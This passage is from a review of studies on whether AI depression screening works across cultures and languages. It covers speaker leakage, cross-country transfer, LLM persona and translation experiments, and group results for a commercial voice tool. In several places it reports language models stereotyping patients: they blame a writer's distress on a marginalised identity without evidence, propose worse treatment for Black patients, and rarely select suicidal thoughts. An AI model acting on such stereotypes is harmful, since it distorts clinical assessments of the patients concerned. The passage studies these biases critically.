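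The overlap between clips makes this even easier. Each clip in the study shared half its length with the next, so under a random split, many test clips would contain a second and a half of sound that was also in the training data.

The team ran the same logistic regression with and without this mistake, which researchers call speaker leakage:

| | Speakers kept apart | Speakers in both sets |
|---|---|---|
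| Mandarin, F1 | 0.628 | 0.856 |
| Mandarin, AUC | 0.706 | 0.933 |
| English, F1 | 0.481 | 0.747 |
| English, AUC | 0.643 | 0.888 |

Another common mistake, using the test data when putting the measurements on a common scale, changed the results by less than 0.001.

Speaker leakage, where the same person's recordings appear in both the training and test data, can make a cultural difference look larger than it is. It raises scores within a language but can't affect a test between an English and a Mandarin dataset, because nobody is in both. The English-trained logistic regression had an F1 of 0.21 on Mandarin, which is about 0.64 below the within-language score with leakage (0.856) and about 0.42 below the score without it (0.628). The 0.42 gap is only a rough estimate, because the result depends heavily on who is in the test. The same type of classifier, trained on Mandarin with the same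 embeddings, scored only 0.463 on the ten held-back speakers.

Earlier studies of this pair of languages also contain this mistake. Pattanayak and colleagues checked the public code of a study that reported an F1 near 0.95 in Mandarin and found that it split clips at random. They say that another study, with 81.1% accuracy in Chinese, also split its data by sample rather than by speaker.

### Retraining a method and transferring a model

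Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same 52 Mandarin speakers in *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* and reported an F1 of up to 89.6%. They kept all of a speaker's recordings in the same part of the data, so speaker leakage doesn't explain the high score. But 89.6% was the best of 50 runs, each starting from different random weights. The average for the same setup was 84.4%, and the best average for any setup was 85.0%. The strongest published result the paper compares itself with is 85.6%, so its claim to a record depends on using its best run instead of an average.

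The researchers first developed the method on Italian speech, using a neural network that compares a person's reading with their spontaneous speech. They then trained the same design from scratch on Mandarin. The paper describes the result as evidence that the method works across languages, although the researchers did not apply the Italian model to Mandarin speakers.

A trained model consists of a design and the weights that training produces. In a transfer test, researchers keep both the design and the weights learned from Italian speakers, and change only the speakers. Tao and colleagues kept the design but trained new weights. Retraining would succeed even if the signs of depression were opposite in the two languages. For instance, if depressed people paused more than other speakers in Italian but less in Mandarin, training would give pauses a positive weight for Italian and a negative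 weight for Mandarin.

The result suggests that the design is worth trying for a developer in China who has labelled recordings, but it doesn't help a clinic that has bought a model trained in Italy. Tao and colleagues distinguish their approach from transfer learning, but they also suggest that it captures acoustic patterns that may be largely independent of language. Their experiment doesn't test that, although they could easily have done so by running the Italian model's weights on their acoustic measurements, which were the same 32 as in the Italian study. They do cite a model trained on English and tested on Mandarin, which had an accuracy of 48.72%.

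The researchers offer brain recordings as further support. Among 33 of the participants, those the model rated as more likely to be depressed tended to have weaker alpha waves just after seeing a frightened face (correlations between −0.37 and −0.49). But the 13 patients and 20 healthy people in this group differed in their alpha waves anyway, so any model that could tell patients from healthy people would probably show a similar correlation. There were no brain recordings from the Italian speakers, and the researchers acknowledge that the link to other languages is speculative.

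The study shows that the speaking task can affect accuracy. Participants read a fable aloud and answered 18 interview questions, six of them positive, six neutral and six negative. Combining the reading with answers to emotional questions gave an average F1 of 84% to 85%, compared with 82% for neutral questions. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but the significance test compared repeated runs on the same 52 people. The difference in accuracy is equal to about one more speaker classified correctly.

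### Faces in a German trial and an American interview

Sadeghi and colleagues gave the recording task a much larger role. Their German data came from a trial of smartphone exercises for depression, with 128 depressed people and 128 healthy ones, all assessed in a clinical interview. The American data were the E-DAIC interviews, in which 66 of 275 people scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. The models used 882 measurements of facial action units, gaze and head position.

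The researchers in the German trial filmed every participant through the same three stages. Participants first watched videos of themselves and read words such as "hopeless" and "happy". They then read negative statements aloud to sad music. Finally, depending on their group, they argued against negative thoughts, made deliberate facial expressions, did both, or matched shapes. The researchers could thus change the task while keeping the country, language and equipment the same.

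A model trained on the first, passive stage of the German trial had an AUC of 0.70 on the American test set, while a model trained on American interviews had an AUC of only 0.58 on the same people. If there were a cultural barrier, the model trained on American interviews would have done better.

But the American test set had only 17 depressed people, so the AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.16. That AUC was also the highest of 14 results, which came from seven combinations of stage and group, each with two ways of labelling the Germans. The others ranged from 0.55 to 0.69. When the researchers trained the same model on 80% of the Germans instead of all of them, its AUC was 0.57. A quarter more training data would not normally make that much difference, so luck probably contributed to the 0.70.

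AUCs were even higher for transfer in the other direction, reaching 0.88 and 1.00 on German participants, but most of those test sets had 13 people or fewer. In a test set of six depressed and seven healthy people, moving one depressed person from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 0.17. On the only larger test set, the AUC was 0.57, compared with 0.66 for a model trained on Germans. The model with an AUC of 1.00 also put nearly everyone in the same category, because its threshold suited the American interviews but not the German exercises.

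Predictions of severity mostly failed. On the concordance correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means none, German-trained models scored at most 0.21 on the Americans, and most scored close to 0. But the American-trained model scored only 0.08, so the German-trained models' low scores can't be attributed to culture.

The study also tested whether mismatched labels were the problem. One set of tests took the Germans' labels from the clinical interview and the Americans' from the PHQ-8, and the other took both from the PHQ-8. Using the same kind of label didn't consistently help, although it changed the labels of about a fifth of the German participants. Of those the interview had classed as healthy, 31 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, and 20 of those it had classed as depressed scored below 10. Only one of the healthy people scored 10 or more on a PHQ-9 that they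 filled in separately, so labels can evidently vary a good deal even within one group of people in one country.

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that the similarity of the recording tasks matters most for transfer, and that passive tasks transfer best. Task similarity plausibly matters, because someone smiling deliberately for an exercise gives a model little information about their usual expression. But the study's results support the conclusion only weakly. The German-trained model that best predicted severity in Americans came from an active exercise. In the passive stage, before the four groups started their different exercises, the accuracy of within-group severity predictions already ranged from 0.00 to 0.31. If groups doing the same thing can differ that much, many of the differences between tasks could also be due to chance.

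### American and Chinese recordings compared

Cameron, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction*, trained separate models on the American dataset E-DAIC and on CMDC, a collection of interviews with 78 people in China. They did not test either country's models on the other country's data. Their best type of network had an AUC of 0.99 on the Chinese data and 0.75 on the American data when it used voice, face and text together. The difference was larger for faces alone (0.98 against 0.65) than for text alone (0.88 against 0.73).

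The researchers mention two possible explanations. Depression might be easier to see and hear in China, or the Chinese interviews might reveal it more clearly. Everyone in the Chinese interviews answered the same 12 clinically approved questions, while the Americans had a looser conversation. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, and considered the recordings too different even for a statistical comparison. They call for a new dataset collected in several countries with a single protocol.

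Results from another Chinese dataset favour the second explanation. Using voice alone, a logistic regression had an AUC of 0.97 on CMDC and 0.69 on E-DAIC. On MODMA, which is also in Mandarin, Pattanayak and colleagues got 0.70 with the same type of classifier. They used different voice measurements and scored clips instead of people, so the comparison isn't exact. But results on two Chinese datasets appear to differ about as much as results on a Chinese and an American one, so a gap of this size could arise without cultural differences.

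The study was mainly about fairness between men and women. With voice alone, the same type of network flagged women 69% as often as men in the Chinese data and equally often in the American data. With text, it flagged women slightly more often than men in both datasets. These ratios don't account for how many of the women and men were depressed, so they don't show that any model was unfair.

*MLlm-DR* (2025) does include a transfer test between similar data. Its researchers trained a language model that also takes voice and video on CMDC, then tested it on American interviews, with the text translated. They compared it with LLaMA-3-8B, a general language model with no training on depression interviews:

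| | LLaMA-3-8B, no such training | Trained on Chinese interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 71% |
| Positive predictive value | 56% | 65% |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Agreement on severity (concordance) | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The Chinese training improved the estimates of severity but left F1 unchanged, and it raised the share of depressed people the model missed from 15% to 29%. This arguably made the model worse for screening, at least at the threshold used, although the paper describes the result as strong generalisation. The comparison also lacks a model trained on American interviews, so it can't show how much accuracy was lost by training on Chinese data instead.

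### Phone data from eight countries

Meegahapola and colleagues did what Cameron's team later called for, although they studied mood rather than depression. In the autumn of 2020, they gave the same app to 678 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and Britain and collected 329,974 mood reports. The models used phone data from around the time of each report to predict whether the student's mood was negative. The table gives the AUC for students in the country where the model was trained and for students in other countries.

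| | Same country | Another country |
|---|---|---|
| New user | 0.41 to 0.62, average 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.55 on average |
| Half of the user's own reports in the training data | 0.78 to 0.98 | 0.66 to 0.73 on average |

The first row matters for screening because a screening tool is normally used on people it has no data on. In that row, the models were no better than chance in any country, including their own. A model trained in Italy scored 0.45 in Denmark, but a model trained in Denmark scored 0.41 on new Danish users, so the Italian model's low score doesn't show that Danish and Italian students express their moods differently.

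The second row shows an advantage for models from the same country, which the paper's abstract emphasises. The researchers present these models as partly personalised, a reasonable aim for an app that people use for months. But they split each user's reports at random rather than by date, so one report could be in the training data and another from the same afternoon in the test data. As with speaker leakage, a model could do well by recognising the person or the situation. Signals from nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can identify a student's bedroom, were among the five most useful measurements in every country.

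It is also unclear why being from the same country would help. Data from other students in the same country were useless for predicting a new user's moods, so the advantage may have come from how the user's own data were combined with the rest. Models trained in one European country worked somewhat better in other European countries than elsewhere, which could reflect similar daily routines. But the study included only 24 students from Denmark and 20 from Mexico, and the researchers warn against strong conclusions.

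### Separating culture from language, task, equipment and label

The studies that moved a model between countries, or could be read as doing so, controlled for very different things:

| Study | What differed besides culture | Trained in the target population | Trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alghowinem and colleagues, voice | task, equipment, original severity scale, sometimes language | average recall 82% to 97% | 40% to 58% |
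| Pattanayak and colleagues, voice | language, task, recording conditions, age | AUC 0.48 to 0.59 on ten speakers | mostly 0 or 1 of 5 depressed speakers found |
| Sadeghi and colleagues, faces | language, task, recording setup, sometimes label | AUC 0.58 in the US | up to 0.70 |
| Meegahapola and colleagues, phones | language, weather, pandemic restrictions | average AUC 0.51 for new users | 0.46 to 0.55 |

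None of these studies isolates the effect of culture. Alghowinem's voice study is the only one with both a strong baseline and a large drop in performance, but it also has the greatest mixture of tasks and equipment. The phone study has the best controls, but its models were already inaccurate for new users, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Its country comparison also reflected more than culture. Most of the universities had moved teaching online because of the pandemic, but the Chinese one had not, and the researchers note that many of the London students came from abroad.

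Models can also do worse on new participants within the same country. Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025), in *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, cite an earlier study in which phone-based depression models trained on one year's participants did worse on the next year's at the same institution. In their own study, they detected anxiety from heart and skin signals in 111 Indian students and in two datasets from the Global North. When both groups had given a speech, models trained on one and tested on the other had an average AUC of 0.62. The average for other combinations of tasks was 0.67. Matching the tasks didn't help, which suggests that task differences don't fully explain the models' poor performance.

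*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* has a better design. Its speakers, in London, Barcelona and the Netherlands, all talked about something they were looking forward to in the next seven days and filled in the PHQ-8. The study analysed only their words, but the same design would suit a voice model. Tao and colleagues cite an analysis of remotely recorded speech from English, Spanish and Dutch speakers, which found that slower speech went with more severe depression in all three languages. All three are European languages without Mandarin's tones, so the finding may not extend much further.

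Even when studies use the same task and questionnaire, differences between speakers of different languages could come from either language or culture. Researchers could separate the two by recording the same bilingual people in both languages, or by recording English speakers in Australia and the United States with the same questions and microphones.

These studies don't report whether the depressed people a model missed had different symptoms from those it detected, so even a clear drop in performance between countries would not show that differences in symptoms caused it. Many of the datasets already include PHQ answers. If the answers to individual questions are available, researchers could compare people with the same total score but different symptoms, and see whether a voice model misses those who report poor sleep and appetite more often than those who report slowed movement.

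## Experiments on large language models

Large language models allow more controlled experiments than voice models, because moving a voice model to another country usually changes the speakers, language, task and equipment all at once. With a large language model, a researcher can present the same case twice and change only the patient's stated nationality or race, or the language of the prompt. If the answers differ by more than they do when the same prompt is run repeatedly, the changed detail must be the cause.

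For example, two prompts could describe the woman with headaches and her symptoms identically, except that one calls her Canadian and the other Chinese. Comparing the responses would show how the model responds to the label, but not whether it recognises depression in people who describe it differently, because her words would be the same in both.

Some researchers ask a language model to assess a patient, as a screening tool would. Others ask it to play the patient, which tests what it associates with depression in a given country.

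### Models playing patients from six countries

*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) had models answer as a depressed person from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India. They had to pick the symptoms they were "experiencing" from a list of 14. Five were somatic: fatigue, disturbed sleep, agitation, weight or appetite change, and genitourinary symptoms. The list didn't include headaches or any other pain, so the woman in the earlier example could not have chosen her main complaint.

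The researchers tested GPT-4o and four small open models: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and a version of DeepSeek. They dropped a sixth, MentaLLaMA, which is trained on mental-health data, because it didn't give usable answers. Each model had to pick one, three or five symptoms. Half the prompts gave only a nationality, and the other half also told the model to consider which symptoms people of that background were likely to express. These combinations made 30 settings in English, and the researchers ran each prompt 100 times.

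They measured the result with an alignment score:

A = P(somatic | Eastern persona) − P(somatic | Western persona)

Each P is the share of chosen symptoms that were somatic, averaged over three countries. A positive score means the model reproduced the pattern usually reported in the clinical literature. When GPT-4o had to pick one symptom and consider the persona's culture, it picked a somatic one 73% of the time for Eastern personas and 38% for Western ones, for a score of 0.35.

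Only two other English settings had positive scores, Llama with 0.08 and Qwen with 0.04. Of the remaining 27 published scores, 12 round to 0.00 and 15 are negative, mostly by 0.05 or less. Telling the models to consider culture had no consistent effect. When the models had to pick one symptom, this instruction raised GPT-4o's score from −0.03 to 0.35 but lowered Qwen's from 0.04 to −0.18.

Sakai and colleagues then prompted the Eastern personas in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. The score rose in 15 of the 30 settings. It rose in all six DeepSeek settings, by 0.14 to 0.23, and fell in all six GPT-4o settings. Among individual models, only DeepSeek showed a statistically significant change, and there was no reliable change overall.

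The published averages imply that 15 of the 30 local-language scores were positive, compared with 3 in English. Half is about what one would expect if changing the language pushed the answers in no particular direction, so the increase may not reflect a real improvement. The test also can't separate the effects of language and culture, because the Western personas always answered in English. An American persona prompted in Japanese might have changed its answers just as much as a Japanese one.

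### The same symptoms for every country

The models changed their answers so little because they kept choosing the same few symptoms. The table shows how often they chose some of the symptoms, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Symptom | English prompts | Local-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 62% | 64% |
| Depressed mood | 59% | 60% |
| Loss of interest | 39% | 27% |
| Anger and irritability | 22% | 41% |
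| Disturbed sleep | 15% | 20% |
| Worthlessness and guilt | 9% | 10% |
| Weight or appetite change | 6% | 11% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0% | 6% |

When Gemma had to pick three symptoms in English, it picked the same three almost every time, regardless of the country. The models' answers also changed little when the prompt didn't mention a nationality. Their default answers were therefore no more Western than Eastern, at least for this list of symptoms.

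The top of this ranking is reasonable, since low mood and fatigue also ranked high in Haroz's collection of interview studies. But sleep problems came up as often as fatigue in the non-Western studies, while the models chose them only about a quarter as often as fatigue in English. Suicidal thoughts were also common in those studies, but the models almost never chose them. Sakai and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress the subject. This experiment doesn't test whether models would also neglect suicidal thoughts when assessing real patients. If they did, that would be more dangerous than failing to show a difference between China and Canada.

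Real patients from one country, such as Parker's Malaysian Chinese patients, also vary much more than these personas did. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that language models expressing emotions as members of three cultural groups similarly gave nearly the same answers every time. The models misrepresented even European Americans, one of the best-documented groups. Running a prompt 100 times therefore measures how much one model's answers vary, not how much 100 patients would differ.

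### Whether models should reproduce the difference

Sakai and colleagues count a positive score as the right answer, but the evidence for that is weaker than their test requires. They acknowledge, citing Simon and Ryder, that the difference in reported symptoms may depend on how researchers ask patients about them. A persona choosing from a list resembles a patient filling in a form, and on Ryder's form the Chinese patients reported fewer psychological symptoms than the Canadians but did not report more somatic ones. A model that imitated these patients perfectly should probably get a positive score, but perhaps a small one.

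The expected answer is even less clear for India. Sakai and colleagues cite the comparison of psychiatrists in Boston and Bangalore, but the two groups ranked similar symptoms among their top four. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has a defect.

A high score wouldn't show that a model can screen people either. Sakai's personas were all depressed, and screening also requires information about how common each symptom is among people who are not depressed.

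A model that did reproduce the difference might apply it to people it doesn't fit. Sakai and colleagues suggest that chatbots could emphasise somatic symptoms for users from Eastern countries and psychological ones for users from Western countries. But a chatbot that asked Parker's Malaysian Chinese patients less about mood would miss a symptom that most of them reported when they saw it on a list. Similarly, a chatbot that asked Canadians less about somatic symptoms could miss depression in someone with headaches. Group differences are a good reason to ask everyone about more symptoms rather than assume which ones a person has.

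There is already evidence that models make such assumptions. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" to the beginning of 1,307 English social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts and compared six models' replies. The added identity made little difference to how often the models recognised suicide risk or suggested crisis services, but it changed how some of them explained the distress.

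When the writer had a marginalised identity, such as Black, gay or disabled, Gemini-3.8-Flash blamed that identity in 4.6% of replies on one dataset and 8.7% on another. The rates were 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities, such as White or Christian, and 14% and 34% for immigrants. In one reply to an immigrant, a model replaced the writer's worries about money with "your immigration status", which the post had not mentioned as a problem.

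Some of these guesses may be true, since discrimination and insecure status do cause distress. But the posts gave no evidence for them, and in a screening interview such a guess could replace a question about symptoms. A prompt written with a clinician reduced the rate across all six models from 1.9% to 0.3% on one dataset and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the other. It also made the models less likely to mention identity, even when that might have helped. The study covers American identities and supportive replies, so it doesn't show how often a stereotype would change an assessment of depression.

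Developers can also try to keep stereotypes out of training data. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes simulated patients who were assigned cultural identities independently of their diagnoses and had to differ from others of the same culture. This should stop a model from learning to associate a disorder with a particular minority. But the project did not match reviewers to the cultures they reviewed, so the reviewers could have approved patients who would seem unrealistic to people from those cultures.

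### The same posts in English and Chinese

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) varied the input language without mentioning nationality. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, matching inputs in English and Chinese. They chose these languages because models have plenty of training text in both.

The researchers began with questionnaires that measure attitudes to mental illness. One item, for example, is about finding it difficult to trust someone with a mental illness. GPT-4o gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese on all seven measures. On a five-point scale about the shame of seeking help, it averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English. Qwen3's answers were more stigmatising in Chinese on six measures and the same in both languages on the seventh. The researchers checked the translated items by translating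 them back. But as with the PHQ-9, the two versions of an item may still not be equivalent, so part of the gap could come from the wording.

Next, the models had to identify stigmatising conversations about a fictional person with depression. GPT-4o found 46.6% of them in English and 42.8% in Chinese, and Qwen3 found 54.7% and 44.1%. False alarms were rare in both languages. The models also expressed more stigma themselves in Chinese. Two models are too few to settle whether this is why they missed more of it, but the results don't suggest a simple link. GPT-4o had the larger language gap on five of the seven attitude measures, while Qwen3 had the larger gap in detection.

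The last test is closest to screening. The models rated depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe, and Xu and Hu compared the ratings with the dataset's labels.

| | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.6% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 41.7% |
| Too low | 18.5% | 21.7% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Too high | 36.9% | 35.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

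GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low in Chinese but not in English, and 11 too low in English but not in Chinese. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they amount to only about three more underestimates per 100 posts in Chinese than in English. In both languages, the models rated posts too high much more often than too low.

The downward shift in Chinese was greatest for posts labelled moderate or severe, where underestimating matters most. Xu and Hu don't report how many of these posts would have fallen below a screening threshold, so readers can't calculate from their figures how many patients would be missed.

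### What translated posts can show

Xu and Hu used DeepL to translate the posts in the severity test, all of which were originally in English. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing the language of a fixed message. Because none of the posts came from a Chinese writer, it doesn't measure how well the models understand depression as Chinese writers express it. For example, Jin and colleagues found that Weibo users who disclosed depression used slightly more positive words than control users did. The translated posts would show this pattern only if their original writers happened to share it.

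The translation may also have made some posts sound milder. When Xu and Hu used Google's translator instead of DeepL, Qwen3 still underestimated 33 posts only in Chinese and 10 only in English. For GPT-4o, the counts were 24 and 15, a difference that could be due to chance. This check used fewer runs, but it suggests that DeepL's wording explains part of GPT-4o's original gap.

Researchers could learn more by having clinicians in China label posts written in Chinese, then translating the posts into English. If the models again gave lower ratings in Chinese, the language of the prompt would be the likely cause. If they gave lower ratings to the English versions instead, translation would be the better explanation. Researchers could also compare the models' accuracy on the Chinese originals with their accuracy on posts originally written in English. This would give some evidence about the effect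 of differences in expression, provided that the labels were comparable.

### Separating language from stated culture

In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) varied language and nationality separately. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 one short message, in English or Chinese, from a friend who can't concentrate and has no energy, and told the models to answer as someone from the United States or China would. The models rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely they were to recommend a therapist.

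| | Depression, English | Depression, Chinese | Therapist, English | Therapist, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.2 | 66.7 | 81.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 46.1 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek both gave lower ratings in Chinese, but nationality affected their depression ratings in opposite ways. GPT-4o rated the friend 2.3 points higher in a Chinese setting than in an American one. DeepSeek, when prompted in English, gave a rating about one point higher in the American setting and was also 13 points more likely to recommend a therapist in that setting. Developers therefore cannot assume that stating a patient's nationality would correct for the effect of language.

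The models had to rate the friend while imitating a person from a particular culture, so a low rating in a Chinese setting could mean that the model detected little depression, or that it was imitating someone who would not call this depression. DeepSeek gave a depression rating of exactly 40 in all 200 of its Chinese runs, but the experiment used only one message, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek would do the same with others.

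### Larger and smaller models

The choice of model can matter more than the language. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) took descriptions of 12 fictional patients with known scores on the Beck Depression Inventory. They changed only each patient's nationality and language, and had GPT-4o-mini play a therapist interviewing the patients. Five models then read the conversations in pairs and judged which patient was more depressed. Each language had 66 pairs, and guessing would be right about half the time. The table leaves out ties.

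| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| Llama3-8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the nationality and language made the conversations less clear about how depressed the patients were. They acknowledge that the judges may be at fault, which seems to be mostly the case in Bengali. The judges all compared the same Bengali conversations, and two were right more than 90% of the time, so the conversations contained the necessary information. The three judges with about 8 billion parameters often failed to use it. In Mandarin, every judge did worse than in English, which better fits the explanation that the conversations were less clear.

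A clinic in Bangladesh that ran a small model on its own computers to keep records private could have a much bigger problem than one using a larger model. But the study used fictional patients described in English, and no clinician or native speaker checked whether the conversations sounded like those of real patients in Dhaka or Delhi.

### Race in psychiatric cases

Indicating a patient's race had little effect on diagnosis in one experiment, but more on treatment. Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, gave ten psychiatric cases to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and a medical version of Llama called NewMes-15. One version of each case didn't indicate the patient's race, one implied that the patient was African American, and one said so. Two psychologists scored the 120 answers for bias.

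Lutton (2025), in *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows*, reports on a study that rated four large language models for racial bias on a scale from 0 to 3. Most scores for diagnosis were 1.5 or lower, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case indicated that the patient was Black. Only for Black patients, one model was more inclined to recommend cutting down on alcohol and another brought up guardianship. Bias was greatest in the schizophrenia cases. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least.

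The 120 answers amount to one per model for each version of each case. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the differences in treatment plans may not have been caused by race. Repeating each prompt, as Sakai and colleagues did, would have shown how much the plans varied by chance.

The small effect on diagnosis is only partly reassuring, because the researchers fixed each patient's symptoms in advance. In the Rutgers clinic records, by contrast, the suspected problem was that clinicians overlooked depression in Black patients with psychotic symptoms. A clinician who overlooks low mood may not write it down, and a model that reads the notes then can't take it into account. Experiments that change only the patient's race leave out this kind of error and any difference in how Black and White patients describe depression.

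### Patients who seem to be coping

A model may also recognise symptoms but decide they don't amount to a disorder. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) studied this using interviews with 555 adults about stressful and positive experiences. The interviewers did not ask directly about symptoms, but 81 of the adults had major depression according to a separate structured clinical interview. Five models read the transcripts, wrote a short explanation and answered yes or no for each disorder.

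GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy for depression, at 86%. But only 14.6% of the participants were depressed, so a model that always answered no would have been right 85% of the time.

The researchers then counted words about symptoms, impaired functioning and coping in GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations. The explanations contained more symptom words for the cases of anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder that the model missed than for those it found. For missed cases of anxiety, they also contained more words about coping, social support or functioning well. For missed cases of depression, the main difference was that they contained fewer words about impairment. Across all three disorders, though, the model was more likely to answer no when its explanation contained words about coping.

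The *DSM* requires significant distress or impairment, so it makes some sense to consider impairment, but a person can be very distressed and still go to work. The word counts come from the model's own explanations, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. The counts would also overstate how much evidence the model had recognised if they included symptoms it mentioned only to rule them out.

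If people in some communities talk more about coping when they are depressed, a model like this might miss more of them, but the study did not compare cultural groups or symptom profiles. Its only related comparison was between White and non-White participants. All five models were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate on depression for the non-White group, with no consistent gap across the other disorders. Accuracy depends on the share of each group that is depressed, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models missed depression more often in non-White participants. There were only about 120 non-White participants, of whom about 18 were depressed if depression was as common among them as in the whole sample.

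### Newer models

Most of these experiments used either small open models or models that are no longer the best available, such as GPT-4o. Goel and colleagues tested the newest model, Gemini-3.8-Flash. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the persona, language or race experiments on GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

Newer models may well have smaller language gaps, since the larger judge models in Xu and Abdullah's study performed much better in Hindi and Bengali than the smaller ones. Stereotyping may not decrease in the same way. Of the six models in Goel's study, Gemini-3.8-Flash was the best at recognising suicide risk, at 96% to 98%, but it was also one of the two that most often attributed a writer's distress to a marginalised identity. Phi-4-mini, a small model that recognised only half of the suicide risk, almost never made that attribution.

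## Screening tools in use and the rules on them

Experiments with fictional patients show what a language model responds to, but a clinic choosing a screening tool needs results from real people, reported separately for the groups it serves. Kintsugi, a Californian start-up that hoped to sell screening software to health systems and insurers, published such results for its tool, which screens for depression by analyzing a person's voice.

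Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media for *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals*. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and answered "How was your day?" in English for at least 25 seconds. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 14,898 were eligible and sent a usable recording. The researchers trained a neural network on 10,442 of these recordings and tested it on the other 4,456, using a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as the reference label. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and owned shares in it.

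The tool returns one of three results: signs of depression detected, not detected, or "further evaluation recommended" when the score falls in between. About a fifth of those tested, 920 people, got the third result, and the accuracy figures exclude them. Among the rest, sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity was 73.5%. If depression was about as common among those 920 as among the rest, the tool detected signs of depression in only about 57% of all the depressed people tested.

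The paper doesn't mention using a separate group to choose the two thresholds. If the researchers chose them using the same people they tested, accuracy would probably be a little lower in new patients.

### Results by race, ethnicity and sex

The last column of the table is an estimate worked out from the widths of the published confidence intervals.

| Group | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Scored 10 or more |
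|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4% (60.7–73.7) | 77.5% (72.8–81.8) | about 38% |
| Black or African American | 72.4% (64.0–79.8) | 75.9% (69.3–81.7) | about 40% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 80.3% (72.6–86.6) | 68.6% (60.1–76.3) | about 50% |
| White | 70.7% (67.7–73.5) | 72.8% (70.0–75.4) | about 48% |
| Women | 74.0% (71.4–76.5) | 68.9% (66.2–71.4) | about 48% |
| Men | 59.3% (54.0–64.4) | 83.9% (80.8–86.7) | about 37% |

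The tool missed about one in three depressed Asian or Pacific Islander participants and one in five depressed Hispanic participants. Chance alone would not usually produce a gap this large, but it is the largest of the six possible gaps between the four ethnic groups. Sensitivity was nearly the same for Black and White participants, a more encouraging result than in the Facebook study, where models barely worked for Black users. But the Black and Hispanic figures are each based on only about 125 depressed people.

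Groups with higher sensitivity mostly had lower specificity, most clearly women compared with men. Sensitivity and specificity added up to 143% for each sex, so the tool was about equally good at telling depressed people from others among men and among women. But it was much more likely to flag women, whether or not they were depressed.

Mazur and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low sensitivity in men. Only 27% of the people in the training data were men, and a model may learn to treat a masculine voice as a sign of health because depression is less common in men. The second reason fits the figures better, because a shortage of training data should have made the tool worse at separating depressed men from other men, and the tool was no worse at this. The tool may have picked up ethnicity from voices in a similar way, since it flagged Hispanic participants most readily and they had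 the highest rate of positive questionnaires.

If so, the tool could reproduce the questionnaire's errors. If Asian participants were more reticent on the form, for example, the tool would have learned to associate voices like theirs with less depression, and its true sensitivity for them could be lower than 67%.

The paper gives no separate accuracy for Native Americans, who made up 1.3% of the test set, or about 58 people. The percentages in the supplement by Mazur and colleagues imply that the tool missed about seven of them and wrongly flagged about four, but these numbers are too small to judge its accuracy for the group. The paper also gives no separate accuracy for people of other or mixed race, although the test set included about 260 of them, enough for a rough estimate. The supplement shows that the tool gave no clear answer for 20% to 22% of people in each of the four larger groups.

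The paper also does not report results by country, first language or accent, although participants stated their country of residence. Everyone spoke English, so the figure for Asian participants does not show how well the tool works for people who would describe their day in Mandarin or Punjabi. Mazur and colleagues describe the voice as a "purely physiologic" measure that avoids the biases of software that interprets words, but the difference between men and women shows that a voice tool can work differently for different groups. The earlier tests on Mandarin speakers give reason to expect problems with other languages.

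### What happened to Kintsugi

Kintsugi later compared its tool with clinicians' diagnoses, a better reference than a questionnaire. Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study* describes a pilot with up to 500 people and a structured clinical interview. Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, told US regulators about a larger study of the same kind in November 2025. Her slides, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, describe the product as "language-agnostic" but give no results from that study by race, language or country.

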